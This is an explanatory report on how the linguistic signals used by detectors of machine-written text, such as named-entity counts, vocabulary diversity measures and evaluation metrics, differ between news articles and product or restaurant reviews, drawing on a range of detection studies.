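# How the linguistic signs of machine-written text differ between news and product reviews

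## What do detectors measure, and what changes between news and reviews?

A detector of machine-written text is a program that labels a text as the work of a person or of a language model, or scores how likely each is. "Machine-written" here means produced by a language model. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022), a survey of the field, also counts text that a machine has only "modified, or extended". This wider definition better fits a lot of real writing, such as a reporter's draft polished by a chatbot, but test collections mostly use the narrow one because researchers usually generate the machine-written half themselves.

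Detectors mostly work from the wording alone, without information about who posted a text or whether it is true. Many rely on linguistic statistics, such as how many names and dates a text contains, how varied its vocabulary is, how long its sentences are, and which tenses and pronouns it uses. Even human-written news articles and product reviews differ on nearly all of these, because the two genres have different purposes and conventions. What a detector learns from machine-written news may therefore be useless or misleading for recognising machine-written reviews.

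Publishers, review sites and regulators have practical reasons to care about machine-written news and reviews. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through a commercial detector called Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly machine-written. They checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed any use of AI. Pangram's makers are among the paper's authors, but a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of a sample of 1,000 articles. For reviews the evidence is less direct. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews to compare verified and unverified reviews around the dates of OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. Trustpilot links verified reviews to a confirmed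 transaction or experience. In the week after such an event, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, and new models accounted for most of the effect. The researchers suspect that firms were attacking competitors, but their method does not identify individual machine-written reviews, and they say they cannot estimate how common these are. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition regulator has accused one provider of selling fake reviews, some of them AI-generated, to about 100 businesses.

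Human readers are a poor substitute for a detection program. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 300 British adults a mixture of real Amazon reviews and reviews written by OpenAI's o1 model. The participants told them apart 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. General-purpose language models did no better on the same task.

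### Three families of detector

The oldest family consists of classifiers on counted linguistic features. Software tags every word in a text with its part of speech, marks the names and dates, and turns the result into a list of numbers. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, used numbers such as the share of very common words, the share of unique words, the mix of nouns and verbs, and how often a text refers back to the same person by another expression. A classifier then learns from labelled examples how much each number should count. In the simplest version it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

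score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here the f's are the feature values, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. Such a classifier runs on an ordinary computer, and anyone can see which features pushed a text towards "machine". Fröhling and Zubiaga built theirs to detect text from GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grover. Newer models have overtaken these, so the particular features they used may work less well now, but the approach is still in use. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) removes one group of features at a time to see which ones a classifier needs, and finds that vocabulary measures matter most consistently.

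Fine-tuned language models work without a list of cues chosen in advance. The builder takes a model that has already learned a great deal about language from unlabelled text, typically BERT, RoBERTa or one of their descendants, adds a small classifying layer, and continues the training on texts labelled "human" and "machine". This training adjusts the model's internal weights until its labels come out right. *M-DAIGT* (2025), a competition in detecting machine text across several domains, says these methods dominate recent work because of their accuracy. However, the cues they use stay hidden. If all the machine-written examples in the training set happened to be longer than the human ones, the model could learn to rely on length, and nobody would notice until the lengths changed. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists poor performance outside the training domains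 as a persistent weakness of trained detectors.

The remaining family scores how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one can feed it a finished text and record how probable it found each word that actually came. The plainest score is the average log-probability:

L = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of words (strictly, of tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model processes) and each term is the log-probability of word i given all the words before it. A higher L means a more predictable text. Machine text tends to score high because generating programs usually favour probable words, whereas people now and then write something the model would hardly have expected. DetectGPT, a well-known refinement, makes many slightly altered copies of the text and compares their probabilities with the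 original's; a model's own output tends to sit near a peak, so that almost any alteration makes it less probable. *DetectRL-X* (2026) tests later methods of this sort, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars among them, alongside fine-tuned models. Many of these methods need no labelled examples at all. They still depend on genre, since a routine weather report is predictable whoever wrote it.

The families of detectors overlap. A feature classifier can use a predictability score as one of its features, as *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out. Another method is watermarking, in which the maker of a language model plants a hidden statistical pattern in its output. Watermarking requires the maker's cooperation and has little to do with how people write in different genres.

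### News and reviews as writing

Two invented passages of about forty words show most of what changes. The first is news:

> The Harlow County council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close Brook Street library, officials said. The building, which opened in 1962, needs $3.4 million in repairs. Council chair Denise Whitlock said residents would use the Eastgate branch from 1 March.

And a review:

> Bought this kettle for my moms kitchen and its honestly great. Boils fast, doesnt drip, looks nice on the counter. Only gripe is the lid, kinda stiff when your hands are wet. Would buy again, just wish it came in red!!

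The news passage contains about nine named entities, which are names, places, organisations, dates, numbers and similar expressions that tagging software marks. The review contains none. The news passage is in the third person and mostly in the past tense, attributes its claims to somebody, and reads as if it had been edited. The review gives an opinion about one kettle, leaves out three apostrophes and switches between tenses. It is also more personal than a count of first-person pronouns would suggest. The count would include only "my", but the writer is also the understood subject of "bought", "would buy" and "wish".

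Real reviews look much like this. Meng and colleagues examined 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products before generating their fake ones. The average review had 30 words, and half had fewer than two sentences. A tenth had fewer than four words, and another tenth had more than 60. More than half contained a misspelling, and one in ten put words in capitals for emphasis. Reviews averaged about two past-tense verbs, and only 12.5% had more than five, which suggests that few tell the full story of a purchase. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, chose reviews for an early experiment in generating fake text because they are short and keep to a few subjects, such as the food and service at a restaurant. The neural networks of the time could not yet sustain a longer text.

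News articles are many times longer than reviews. Those that Russell and colleagues collected averaged 787 tokens, which is probably around 600 words. Length alone changes what a detector can do, because a rate computed from 30 words varies far more than one computed from 600. One extra name raises the share of names by more than three percentage points in a 30-word review, but by less than 0.2 points in a 600-word article.

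"News" is also less uniform than the council report suggests. The same newspapers publish opinion columns, which argue in the first person. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, against 0.7% of news articles. Including such columns in a test collection labelled "news" can change its pronoun counts.

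### Signal and baseline level

None of these differences between the genres helps a detector by itself. What helps is a difference between human and machine writing inside one genre. For a given feature and a given body of texts, call this difference the signal:

signal = average human value − average machine value

A positive signal means that a feature's value is higher in human text than in machine text, and a negative signal means that it is lower. The baseline level is the feature's usual value in a genre, whoever wrote the text. News has a high baseline level of names and dates, but machine-written news could still have more or fewer of them than human news.

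In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, 25 real reviews averaged 1.12 writing mistakes each and 25 machine-written ones averaged 0.76, a signal of +0.36 mistakes per review. But the machine-written reviews were also longer, averaging 66 words against 36. Dividing average mistakes by average length gives about 3.1 mistakes per 100 words for people and 1.1 for the machine, a signal of roughly +2. The signal is therefore weak when measured per review but fairly strong when measured per 100 words. The number of mistakes varied between reviews with a standard deviation of about two, several times the per-review signal, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups. With only 25 reviews in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

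The machine-written reviews contained mistakes because the researchers had instructed the model to write casually and aim for about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Without that instruction, the gap between human and machine reviews would presumably have been wider, so a signal depends on the model and prompt as well as the genre. In edited news, mistakes ought to be nearly worthless as a signal, because copy editors remove most human mistakes and the human and machine rates both end up close to zero.

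Baseline levels can also differ between genres while the signal stays the same. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that human news has 12 capital letters per 100 words and machine news has 10, while human reviews have 4 and machine reviews have 2. The signal is +2 in both genres, but a rule learned from news, "fewer than 11 means machine", would label the typical review as machine-written whether a human or a machine wrote it.

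Researchers use the term "domain" for the body of texts that a detector is trained or tested on, usually one genre from one source, such as Yelp reviews. In-domain testing uses new texts of the kind the detector was trained on, while unseen-domain testing uses a kind that was absent from its training. Domain shift is the difference between the texts a detector was trained on and those it is later used on. It can occur even within one genre. For example, moving from Amazon reviews of kettles to Yelp reviews of restaurants changes the subject matter and perhaps the typical length.

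### How to score a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to pick the decision threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text machine-written. Once the threshold is fixed, every text falls into one of four boxes. Suppose a detector labels 200 reviews, of which a model wrote 20:

| | Labelled human | Labelled machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 171 | 9 | 180 |
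| Written by a model | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, which here is (171 + 12) / 200, or 91.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a program would get by labeling every text "human".

Macro F1 is harder to inflate. For the machine class, precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written (12 of 21, or 0.57), and recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught (12 of 20, or 0.60). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.59. The same formula gives 0.95 for the human class. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.77. The program that calls everything human gets 0.47, because its F1 on the machine class is zero.

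Both measures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three machine texts score 9, 7 and 4 and three human texts score 6, 3 and 2, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If every score then rises by four points because the texts come from a new domain, the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.89. But with the threshold left at 5, all six texts now count as machine-written, including the three by people. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC on an unseen domain and still be useless there at its current threshold. A low macro F1 may mean that the scores no longer separate machine text from human text, or only that the threshold is in the wrong place.

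A false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels "machine". The table shows 9 among 180 human texts, a false positive rate of 5%. But only 21 texts were flagged in total, so 43% of the flags are wrong. Fröhling and Zubiaga consider this error especially serious because an automatic filter could shut out people whose style happens to resemble a machine's. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* cites earlier work in which neural detectors labelled between 48% and 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

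Russell and colleagues cite an outside evaluation that found a false positive rate of only 0.08% for Pangram. If that rate held for their 186,000 newspaper articles, about 150 of the some 17,000 flagged articles would be wrongly flagged.

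## Do names, dates and numbers mark machine text equally in news and in reviews?

Names, dates and numbers probably don't mark machine text equally in news and in reviews. In a large Danish count, machine-written news articles contained fewer names and numbers than human ones. The evidence for reviews is thinner, and in the published examples machine-written reviews contain sometimes fewer and sometimes more of these details than human ones, depending on what was in the prompt. Even in news, the difference is too small to identify a machine-written text by itself, and a detector that already counts proper nouns and numerals seems to gain almost nothing from counting entities as well.

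### How software counts entities

Tagging software learns from texts in which people have marked the entities by hand. It then marks each entity in a new text and gives it a type from a fixed list. Common types are PERSON, ORG for organisations, GPE for countries and cities, DATE, MONEY, CARDINAL for plain numbers, and ORDINAL for words such as "first" and "second". Dividing the number of entities of one type by the number of tokens in the text gives a feature that a classifier can use. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* uses nineteen such features, one for each of eighteen types and one for the total.

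The nine entities in the invented council report are one PERSON (Denise Whitlock), three DATEs (Tuesday, 1962 and 1 March), one MONEY entity ($3.4 million), one CARDINAL (the 7–2 vote) and three places or buildings (Harlow County, Brook Street library and Eastgate). The report is 40 words long, so it has 22.5 entities per 100 words, while the kettle review has none.

A real tagger might label "Harlow County council" as an organisation, which would change the type counts but not the total. Reviews cause a bigger problem because taggers rely partly on capital letters and can miss a shop that a reviewer types as "walmart". A model would normally write "Walmart", so the tagger would report a difference in names where the two texts differ only in capitals.

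### What MAGE found

*MAGE* (2023), a benchmark for detectors of machine text, includes an early comparison of entities in human and machine writing. Its human texts come from ten domains. Two are news (XSum and TLDR), one is Yelp reviews, and the rest include Reddit stories, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific abstracts. Its machine texts come from 27 language models, all from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and the first LLaMA models.

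The models worked from three kinds of prompt. A continuation prompt gives the first 30 words of a human text for the model to continue. A topical prompt gives a headline or another topic, and a specified prompt also names the source, such as BBC News. Only OpenAI's models received topical and specified prompts. In XSum, these account for 6,000 of the 33,000 machine texts generated before filtering. For Yelp, 1,000 reviews and 27 models yielded 26,235 texts after filtering, about what continuation prompts alone would produce. The machine-written reviews therefore all seem to begin with 30 words by a real customer.

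To compare entities, the researchers ran a tagger called Stanza over the human and machine texts and measured how far apart the two distributions of entity types were. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

D = √( ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M) ), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P lists the share of each entity type in human text (say, 30% dates), Q does the same for machine text, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) over all entity types. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two texts have no entity type in common. Suppose human text has equal numbers of names and dates, while machine text has three names for every date. M is then 62.5% names and 37.5% dates, and D is about 0.22.

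This distance has no direction, so a large D for dates could mean that the machine wrote too many or too few. It also doesn't measure the total number of entities, because the shares always add up to one. A model that wrote half as many entities of every type would get a distance of zero.

When the researchers looked at one domain at a time and a single model, GPT-J-6B from 2021, the distribution of entity types differed noticeably between human and machine text. The researchers suggested that a detector could use DATE and ORDINAL tags as shortcuts. But when they pooled all the domains and models, they found no significant difference in entity types.

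But pooling genres can also hide a signal that exists in each one. For example, human news might have 10 dates per 1,000 words and machine news 6, while human reviews have 2 and machine reviews 6. In an equal mix of the two genres, human and machine text would both average 6, so the difference would disappear even though dates are informative in each genre. MAGE's pooled result does not rule out this kind of cancellation. The shortcut is best treated as a historical finding, since it concerns a small model that is now five years old.

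### In news, models drop facts even when they have them

One of MAGE's headline prompts asks for an article about a photographer who has accused Taylor Swift of "double standards" in her row with Apple. The prompt contains two names. A reporter would also know who the photographer was, when the complaint appeared and what Apple had said. A model without this information can make up a name, or it can write "the photographer" throughout and so lower the entity count.

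*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* includes machine-written football reports with invented details. Given the opening of a report on a match between Wigan and Ipswich, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 credits Ipswich's second goal to Luke Chambers, from a corner by Jay Emmanuel-Thomas, but in the real report Freddie Sears scored it. In another example, LLaMA-13B quotes a manager called Jackie McNamara, while the manager in the real report is Ray McKinnon. A tagger counts a wrong name the same as a right one, so these errors don't lower the number of names it finds.

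Some models leave a placeholder such as "[your name]" instead. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, removed these placeholders from machine text before training their detectors, because they would have made it too easy to identify. They also removed article dates from the human texts. Both steps are sensible, but they change the entity counts. Their news prompts also included a summary of the story's main points, which can contain a victim's name, age and place of death, so their models had less to make up than a model given only a headline.

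Missing facts cannot be the whole explanation, because models also omit names that appear in the text they are given. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Llama 4 model rewrote articles from a collection of 104,761 Danish news stories. The machine-written articles had fewer named entities than the human ones (by 0.33 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the model) and fewer numbers (by 0.43 to 0.46). DeepSeek's articles had fewer of both even though they were longer than the journalists', so length does not explain its shortfall.

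This gap is real but modest. If entity counts in human and machine text followed bell curves of equal width, a detector using only these counts would have an AUROC of roughly 0.59 to 0.64.

Johansen and Baumann also compared each rewrite with its source. The models left out 24–38% of the source's named entities, and 12–27% of the entities in their own articles were new. They altered numbers less, leaving out 10–28% and adding only 1–5%. Some of the "new" entities may be source entities in another form, such as an abbreviation, so these figures do not measure invention directly.

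Journalists also drop names when they adapt agency copy, but DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped more in a study of 1,700 articles from Ritzau, the Danish news agency. Given the same article and target newspaper as the journalist, the model omitted 25.4% of the named entities and the journalist 11.8%. The gap was much narrower for numbers, at 14.8% against 11.3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt asked for a thorough restructuring while the journalists followed their own editors' wishes. The model omitted less when prompts asked for minimal edits or told it to keep sources and figures, and more when they asked for a wire-style summary, so a newspaper could weaken this signal by changing one line of its prompt.

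*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compares which kinds of expression occur in news, not how many numbers an article contains. Several of the frequent grammatical entries that appeared only in machine-written news were numeric, while only the human writers used phrases like "a couple dozen". These results don't necessarily contradict the finding on numbers, because machine-written news could easily contain fewer numbers overall even if the numbers it has are written more formally.

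### In reviews, the prompt supplies the name

Amazon buyers have little reason to name the product in a review and can just write "it", because the name is at the top of the page. A prompt asking a model for a review usually includes the full name. Xia and colleagues' plain prompt gives the product name, a title for the review, a star rating and a length, and Meng and colleagues also supplied the product's features, description and price. Machine-written reviews might therefore contain more names than human ones, which would be the reverse of the pattern in news.

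An example in Xia and colleagues' appendix lets one look at this directly. The product is an indoor HDTV antenna made by Homasy, and its long listing name also mentions a built-in amplifier and a "50 Mile Range". The appendix prints a buyer's review and six versions by Llama 3.3 70B, each from a different prompt. A hand count of the buyer's review and three of the machine versions gives the following (software might differ by an entity or two):

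| Version | Words | Entities | What they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | about 170 | 6 | "a couple of years ago", "two" (twice), "one", "second" (twice) |
| Model, plain prompt | 50 | 1 | a distance of 30 miles |
| Model, after three sample reviews | about 210 | 9 | the product, five TV networks, a number of channels, two distances |
| Model, imitating the style of a sample | about 90 | 2 | the product, the age of the writer's father |

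The buyer never names the product or its maker. Two of the six machine versions do, and the one that imitates a sample copies a large part of the name in quotation marks, as few customers would. The other four, including the one from the plain prompt, just say "this antenna". Most of the versions therefore don't support the claim that this example was meant to illustrate, that models repeat the product name. The two prompts that led to the name did not include a star rating, so the model may have used the name because it had little other information, but one example is not enough to tell.

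The numbers are more consistent. Five of the six machine versions mention a distance in miles, apparently prompted by the "50 Mile Range" in the product name. The buyer mentions no distance, but counts the TVs in the house and plans a second tuner. A total entity count would mostly hide this contrast, because the buyer's 3.5 entities per 100 words fall between the plain-prompt version's 2 and the 4.3 of the version with three samples. Separate counts for QUANTITY and ORDINAL might show it.

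Restaurant reviews seem to follow a different pattern. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* prints Yelp reviews next to continuations by text-davinci-003. The examples were chosen to illustrate emotional language, not names. In one, the customer goes on to mention a restaurant called Rita's, the city of Phoenix, a nearby motorway, someone called Aaron and a dish called Playa Bonita. The model's version mentions "a pizza joint and a Mexican restaurant" and has no names beyond those in the shared opening. In another, a customer at a restaurant called Casbah eats greens from Three Sisters Farms, while the model's version praises mushroom toast and paella.

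In these examples, human restaurant reviewers use more names than the model does, as journalists do. This makes sense because a diner, like a reporter at a council meeting, describes an event the model has no information about, whereas an Amazon buyer describes an object whose specifications are in the prompt. Grouping restaurant and product reviews together may therefore average two opposite signals.

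Counts that would test this are hard to find. Lerman and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine-written reviews were less specific than human ones, but a review can give a product's full name and still describe it vaguely. Results from other genres conflict. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites one study in which machine-written tweets contained more personal names and fewer dates than human ones, and another in which machine text contained fewer personal references. A convincing test would count names, dates and numbers in human and machine reviews of the same products and restaurants, and vary how much information the prompt gives about them.

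### Do entity counts add anything to a detector?

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* removed its nineteen entity features from a classifier with 284 features, and macro F1 went from 0.832 to 0.833. In single-domain classifiers, it fell from 0.803 to 0.799 on Yelp, stayed at 0.945 on XSum and rose from 0.916 to 0.918 on TLDR. Names and dates can still differ between human and machine text, but a detector may not need them if its other features capture the same difference. On this evidence, detectors can do without them about equally well in news and in reviews.

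The most likely reason is that the entity tags largely duplicate other features. The classifier also counted parts of speech, including proper nouns and numerals, and all nine entities in the council report contain one or the other. Entity tags add little beyond distinguishing people from companies and catching phrases such as "last week" that contain neither a proper noun nor a numeral. The classifier also counted words that occur only once in the whole collection, many of which are probably the surnames of minor footballers. To find out how much names matter, one would have to remove the entity and part-of-speech features together and exclude names from the rare-word count.

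These tests may also understate how useful names are in practice, because nearly all the machine texts are continuations that keep the human writer's first 30 words. Both Casbah reviews name the restaurant because its name is in the opening they share. In a short review, that opening can be a large part of the text. A fake review written from a product listing has no human opening.

Xia and colleagues tested whether names explain why detectors fail on new domains. They correlated the change in each feature between the training and test domains with the detector's accuracy. For personal names, the correlation was 0.03 with one type of detector and 0.07 with the other, where 1 is a perfect relationship. When the model that wrote the text changed instead of the domain, the correlation reached 0.38 with one of the detectors. So names seem to matter more when the model is unfamiliar than when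 the genre is.

But the method could easily miss an effect between news and reviews. The study also covers scientific abstracts and question answering, so only two of its sixteen combinations of training and test domain pair news with reviews. The change is also signed, so if it is +4 when a detector moves from news to reviews, it is −4 in the other direction. If accuracy fell equally in both directions, the linear correlation between those two points would be zero, no matter how much of the drop the names caused.

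## Is machine text less varied in vocabulary in both genres?

In news, machine text probably has a slightly less varied vocabulary than human text. Published counts for product reviews are hard to find. In student essays, recent models use a more varied vocabulary than people. Vocabulary measures were still the most useful features in a large 2026 test of linguistic detectors, for both news and restaurant reviews, but some of their usefulness may come from the length of the texts and the make-up of the test collection.

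### Five vocabulary measures

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words in a text, its types, divided by the number of all its words, its tokens:

TTR = types / tokens

"The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types, so its TTR is 0.8.

The type-token ratio (TTR) falls as a text gets longer. The first sentence of the invented council report has 15 words and no repeats, so its TTR is 1. By the end of the second sentence, "the" and "in" have each been repeated, leaving 24 different words out of 26, or 0.92. By the end of the report, it is 35 out of 40, or 0.88. The ratio falls even if the writing gets no more monotonous, because English constantly needs words like "the" and an article keeps returning to its subject. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, two BBC football reports of 978 and 1,191 tokens have TTRs of 0.28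 and 0.29, while the 41-word kettle review scores 0.98. Short reviews therefore look more varied than long articles, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this problem by using stretches of equal length. Software slides a window of W words along the text, one word at a time, works out the TTR inside each window and averages the results:

MATTR = (TTR₁ + TTR₂ + … + TTRₘ) / m, where m = n − W + 1

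Here n is the number of words in the text. With a window of 50 words, a common choice, a 1,000-word article no longer scores lower just for being long. But the average Amazon review in the sample by Meng and colleagues had 30 words, too few to fill one window. A word's influence on the score also depends on its position, a problem Bestgen (2025) points out in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*. In a 60-word review, which has 11 windows, the first word falls in only one window, while the words in the middle fall in all 11.

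The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of tokens it takes for a text's TTR to drop to a threshold, usually 0.72, with the count restarting each time it does. A higher value means a more varied vocabulary. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of learners' speech in which length affected MTLD less than TTR in texts of at least 100 tokens.

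The kettle review shows what can go wrong in shorter texts. Its only repeated word is "the", so its ratio ends at 40/41 and never gets near 0.72. The usual remedy is to treat the unfinished segment as a fraction of a whole one, according to how far the ratio has fallen:

(1 − 40/41) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.087

Dividing 41 words by 0.087 segments gives an MTLD of about 470. If the reviewer had repeated one more word, the score would have been half that.

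Another solution is to reduce all texts to the same length. *Measuring lexical diversity in texts* (Bestgen, 2024) tested indices that do this on three collections of learners' writing. The indices removed the effect of text length, but their results depended on the length chosen. This makes it awkward to compare genres, because a length that suits reviews covers only the first paragraph or so of a news article.

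The number of words that occur only once (hapax legomena) is a measure of rare vocabulary. ELFEN's *Feature Overview*, the documentation of a program that extracts linguistic features, lists two versions. One counts words that occur once in the text itself, and the council report has 31 of these. The other counts words that occur once in the whole collection. If the collection is large, the report might have only one such word, "Whitlock", or none.

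Lexical density has more to do with grammar than with variety:

lexical density = (nouns + verbs + adjectives + adverbs) / tokens

ELFEN doesn't count the tag for proper nouns here, so names seem to count as tokens but not as content words. Counted by hand this way, the council report has about 16 content words out of 40, or 0.40, and the kettle review has about 25 out of 41, or 0.61. If its nine proper nouns counted too, the council report would reach 0.63. A news article can therefore have a low density because it contains many names.

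### How length can reverse the result

The machine-written versions of the two football reports have much higher type-token ratios, but they are also much shorter, at 160 and 190 tokens. A hand count of the first 50 words after the human and machine versions part, for these reports and two of the paper's Yelp reviews, gives a different picture:

| Text, and model that continued it | TTR of whole text: human / machine | Different words in 50: human / machine |
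|---|---|---|
| Raith v Dundee United report, LLaMA-13B | 0.28 / 0.68 | 47 / 45 |
| Wigan v Ipswich report, text-davinci-003 | 0.29 / 0.56 | 44 / 42 |
| Restaurant review, text-davinci-003 | not given | 38 / 37 |
| Car-hire review, text-davinci-003 | not given | 41 / 36 |

At equal length, the journalists' vocabulary is slightly more varied than the models', so the whole-text ratios were misleading. The journalists' whole-text ratios may also be low because BBC match reports often include a minute-by-minute log full of stock phrases. The customers' vocabulary is also slightly more varied than the models'. In the car-hire example, the model shifts from the customer's complaint to an apology from the company, and uses "apologize" twice. The researchers picked these four old machine texts as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

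Both football reports also have more distinct words in 50 than either review, partly because they name so many players. Comparing whole texts would normally make the reviews look more varied instead.

Length can also bias the comparison in the other direction, making machine text look less varied when it is longer than the human text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers by human experts and 12 language models. The human reviews averaged 155 words and had a TTR of 0.73. The models' reviews averaged between 194 and 516 words, with TTRs from 0.57 to 0.70. Length could account for much of this gap, but not all of it. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest TTR even though it wrote the shortest machine reviews, and their average length was only 39 words more than that of the human reviews, which is too little to explain a drop from 0.73 to 0.57.

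### Less varied than whom?

Most researchers up to 2025 found that machine text had a less varied vocabulary than human text. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* lists seven studies with this result and two with the opposite. Of the survey's 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so the usual finding may mainly describe one old model.

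The evidence from news mostly agrees with the survey. *GenTREC* (2025) compares machine-written documents with TREC Disks 4–5, a search engine test collection made up largely of newspaper and news agency articles. The human documents were more varied on every measure, including MTLD, which is little affected by text length, so length is unlikely to explain the result. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, human news writers used about twice as many different dictionary entries as any single model.

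But that comparison is between many journalists and one model. When the researchers pooled the models, the machine text was more varied, with 2,398 entries that the human text lacked, while the human text had 1,721 that the machine text lacked. A newspaper's articles can have a large vocabulary between them even if each one is repetitive, so this kind of count is little help in judging whether a single article looks machine-written.

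Essays give the opposite result. Fredrick and Craven (2025), in *Lexical diversity, syntactic complexity, and readability*, compared 50 essays by university students in the United Arab Emirates, all non-native English speakers, with 50 by GPT-4 Turbo. The students wrote in class for 30 minutes, and the model received the same questions and a target length equal to the students' average. The machine essays were more varied, with a TTR of 0.69 against the students' 0.61 and an MTLD of 118 against 67. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of machine-text detection in Russian, compares this result with the survey's and concludes that whether machine text is more or less varied than human text depends on who wrote the human text.

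That is plausible, but the contrast can't establish it, because the model and the kind of text differ as well. The survey cites better evidence that the model matters, a comparison in which human essays were more varied than GPT-3.5's but less varied than GPT-4's. The human group was the same both times, so only the change of model can have reversed the result.

In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) asked 240 people to write a short essay on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising. Half were native speakers of English, and each half included equal numbers of people with high school, bachelor's, master's and doctoral qualifications. Four ChatGPT models each wrote 30 essays on the same question. The researchers used MATTR with a 50-word window and counted all forms of a word as one.

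All eight human groups scored between 38.3 and 38.7 different words per window, so education and first language evidently made little difference here. That counts against the simplest version of Kirichenko's explanation. The models all scored higher than every human group, from 41.3 for GPT-3.5 to 45.0 for o4-mini. A classifier using four diversity measures, none of them a simple word count, labelled 70 of 72 test essays correctly.

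It doesn't rule out a broader version, though. GPT-3.5 was more varied than people in this experiment and less varied in the one the survey cites, so something besides the model must matter, perhaps the writers, the question or the measure. Kendro and colleagues suggest that their writers may have hurried because they were paid a flat fee. Effort also differs between news and reviews. Journalists and their editors try to avoid repeating words, while most customers just type a few lines. A current model would therefore probably be less varied than a newspaper but perhaps more varied than the average product review. Testing this would take human and machine reviews of the same products at matched lengths.

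### 284 features on ten domains

A detector can use a vocabulary difference whose direction varies, as long as the direction is consistent in the texts the detector examines. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* tests how far this holds. The researchers started from the ten domains and 27 models of MAGE, kept the texts that continue human-written openings, and added text from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout and GLM-5.2, for a total of 30 models. They calculated 284 features in eleven groups. The largest group has 77 features based on psychological ratings of words, such as how concrete they are. The lexical richness group has only three: TTR, lexical density, and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the same data split (training, validation or test).

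The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It first rescales every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in the training texts. Its score is a weighted sum, as in the simple classifier described earlier. Training finds the weights that leave the widest gap between human and machine texts, with a penalty for each text that falls on the wrong side or inside the gap. The researchers gave the human class extra weight because the training data contains 93,318 human texts and 249,753 machine texts.

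The classifier based on linguistic features reached a macro F1 of 0.832 when trained and tested on all ten domains together, while Longformer, a fine-tuned language model, reached 0.907. When both the domains and the text-generating models were new, the linguistic classifier scored higher, with 0.811 against 0.703 for Longformer. But their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.883 and 0.892, so Longformer ranked the new texts about equally well and scored lower mainly because its classification threshold no longer fitted.

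The results for news and Yelp reviews show how much each domain depends on vocabulary. XSum consists of BBC articles, and TLDR consists of short items from a technology newsletter.

| | XSum | TLDR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, trained on this domain | 0.945 | 0.916 | 0.803 |
| Macro F1, trained on the nine others | 0.910 | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Change without lexical richness, in-domain | −11.1 points | −9.9 | −8.6 |
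| Change without lexical richness, unseen | −27.8 points | −10.4 | −12.6 |
| Change without named entities, unseen | −0.3 points | +1.2 | −0.3 |

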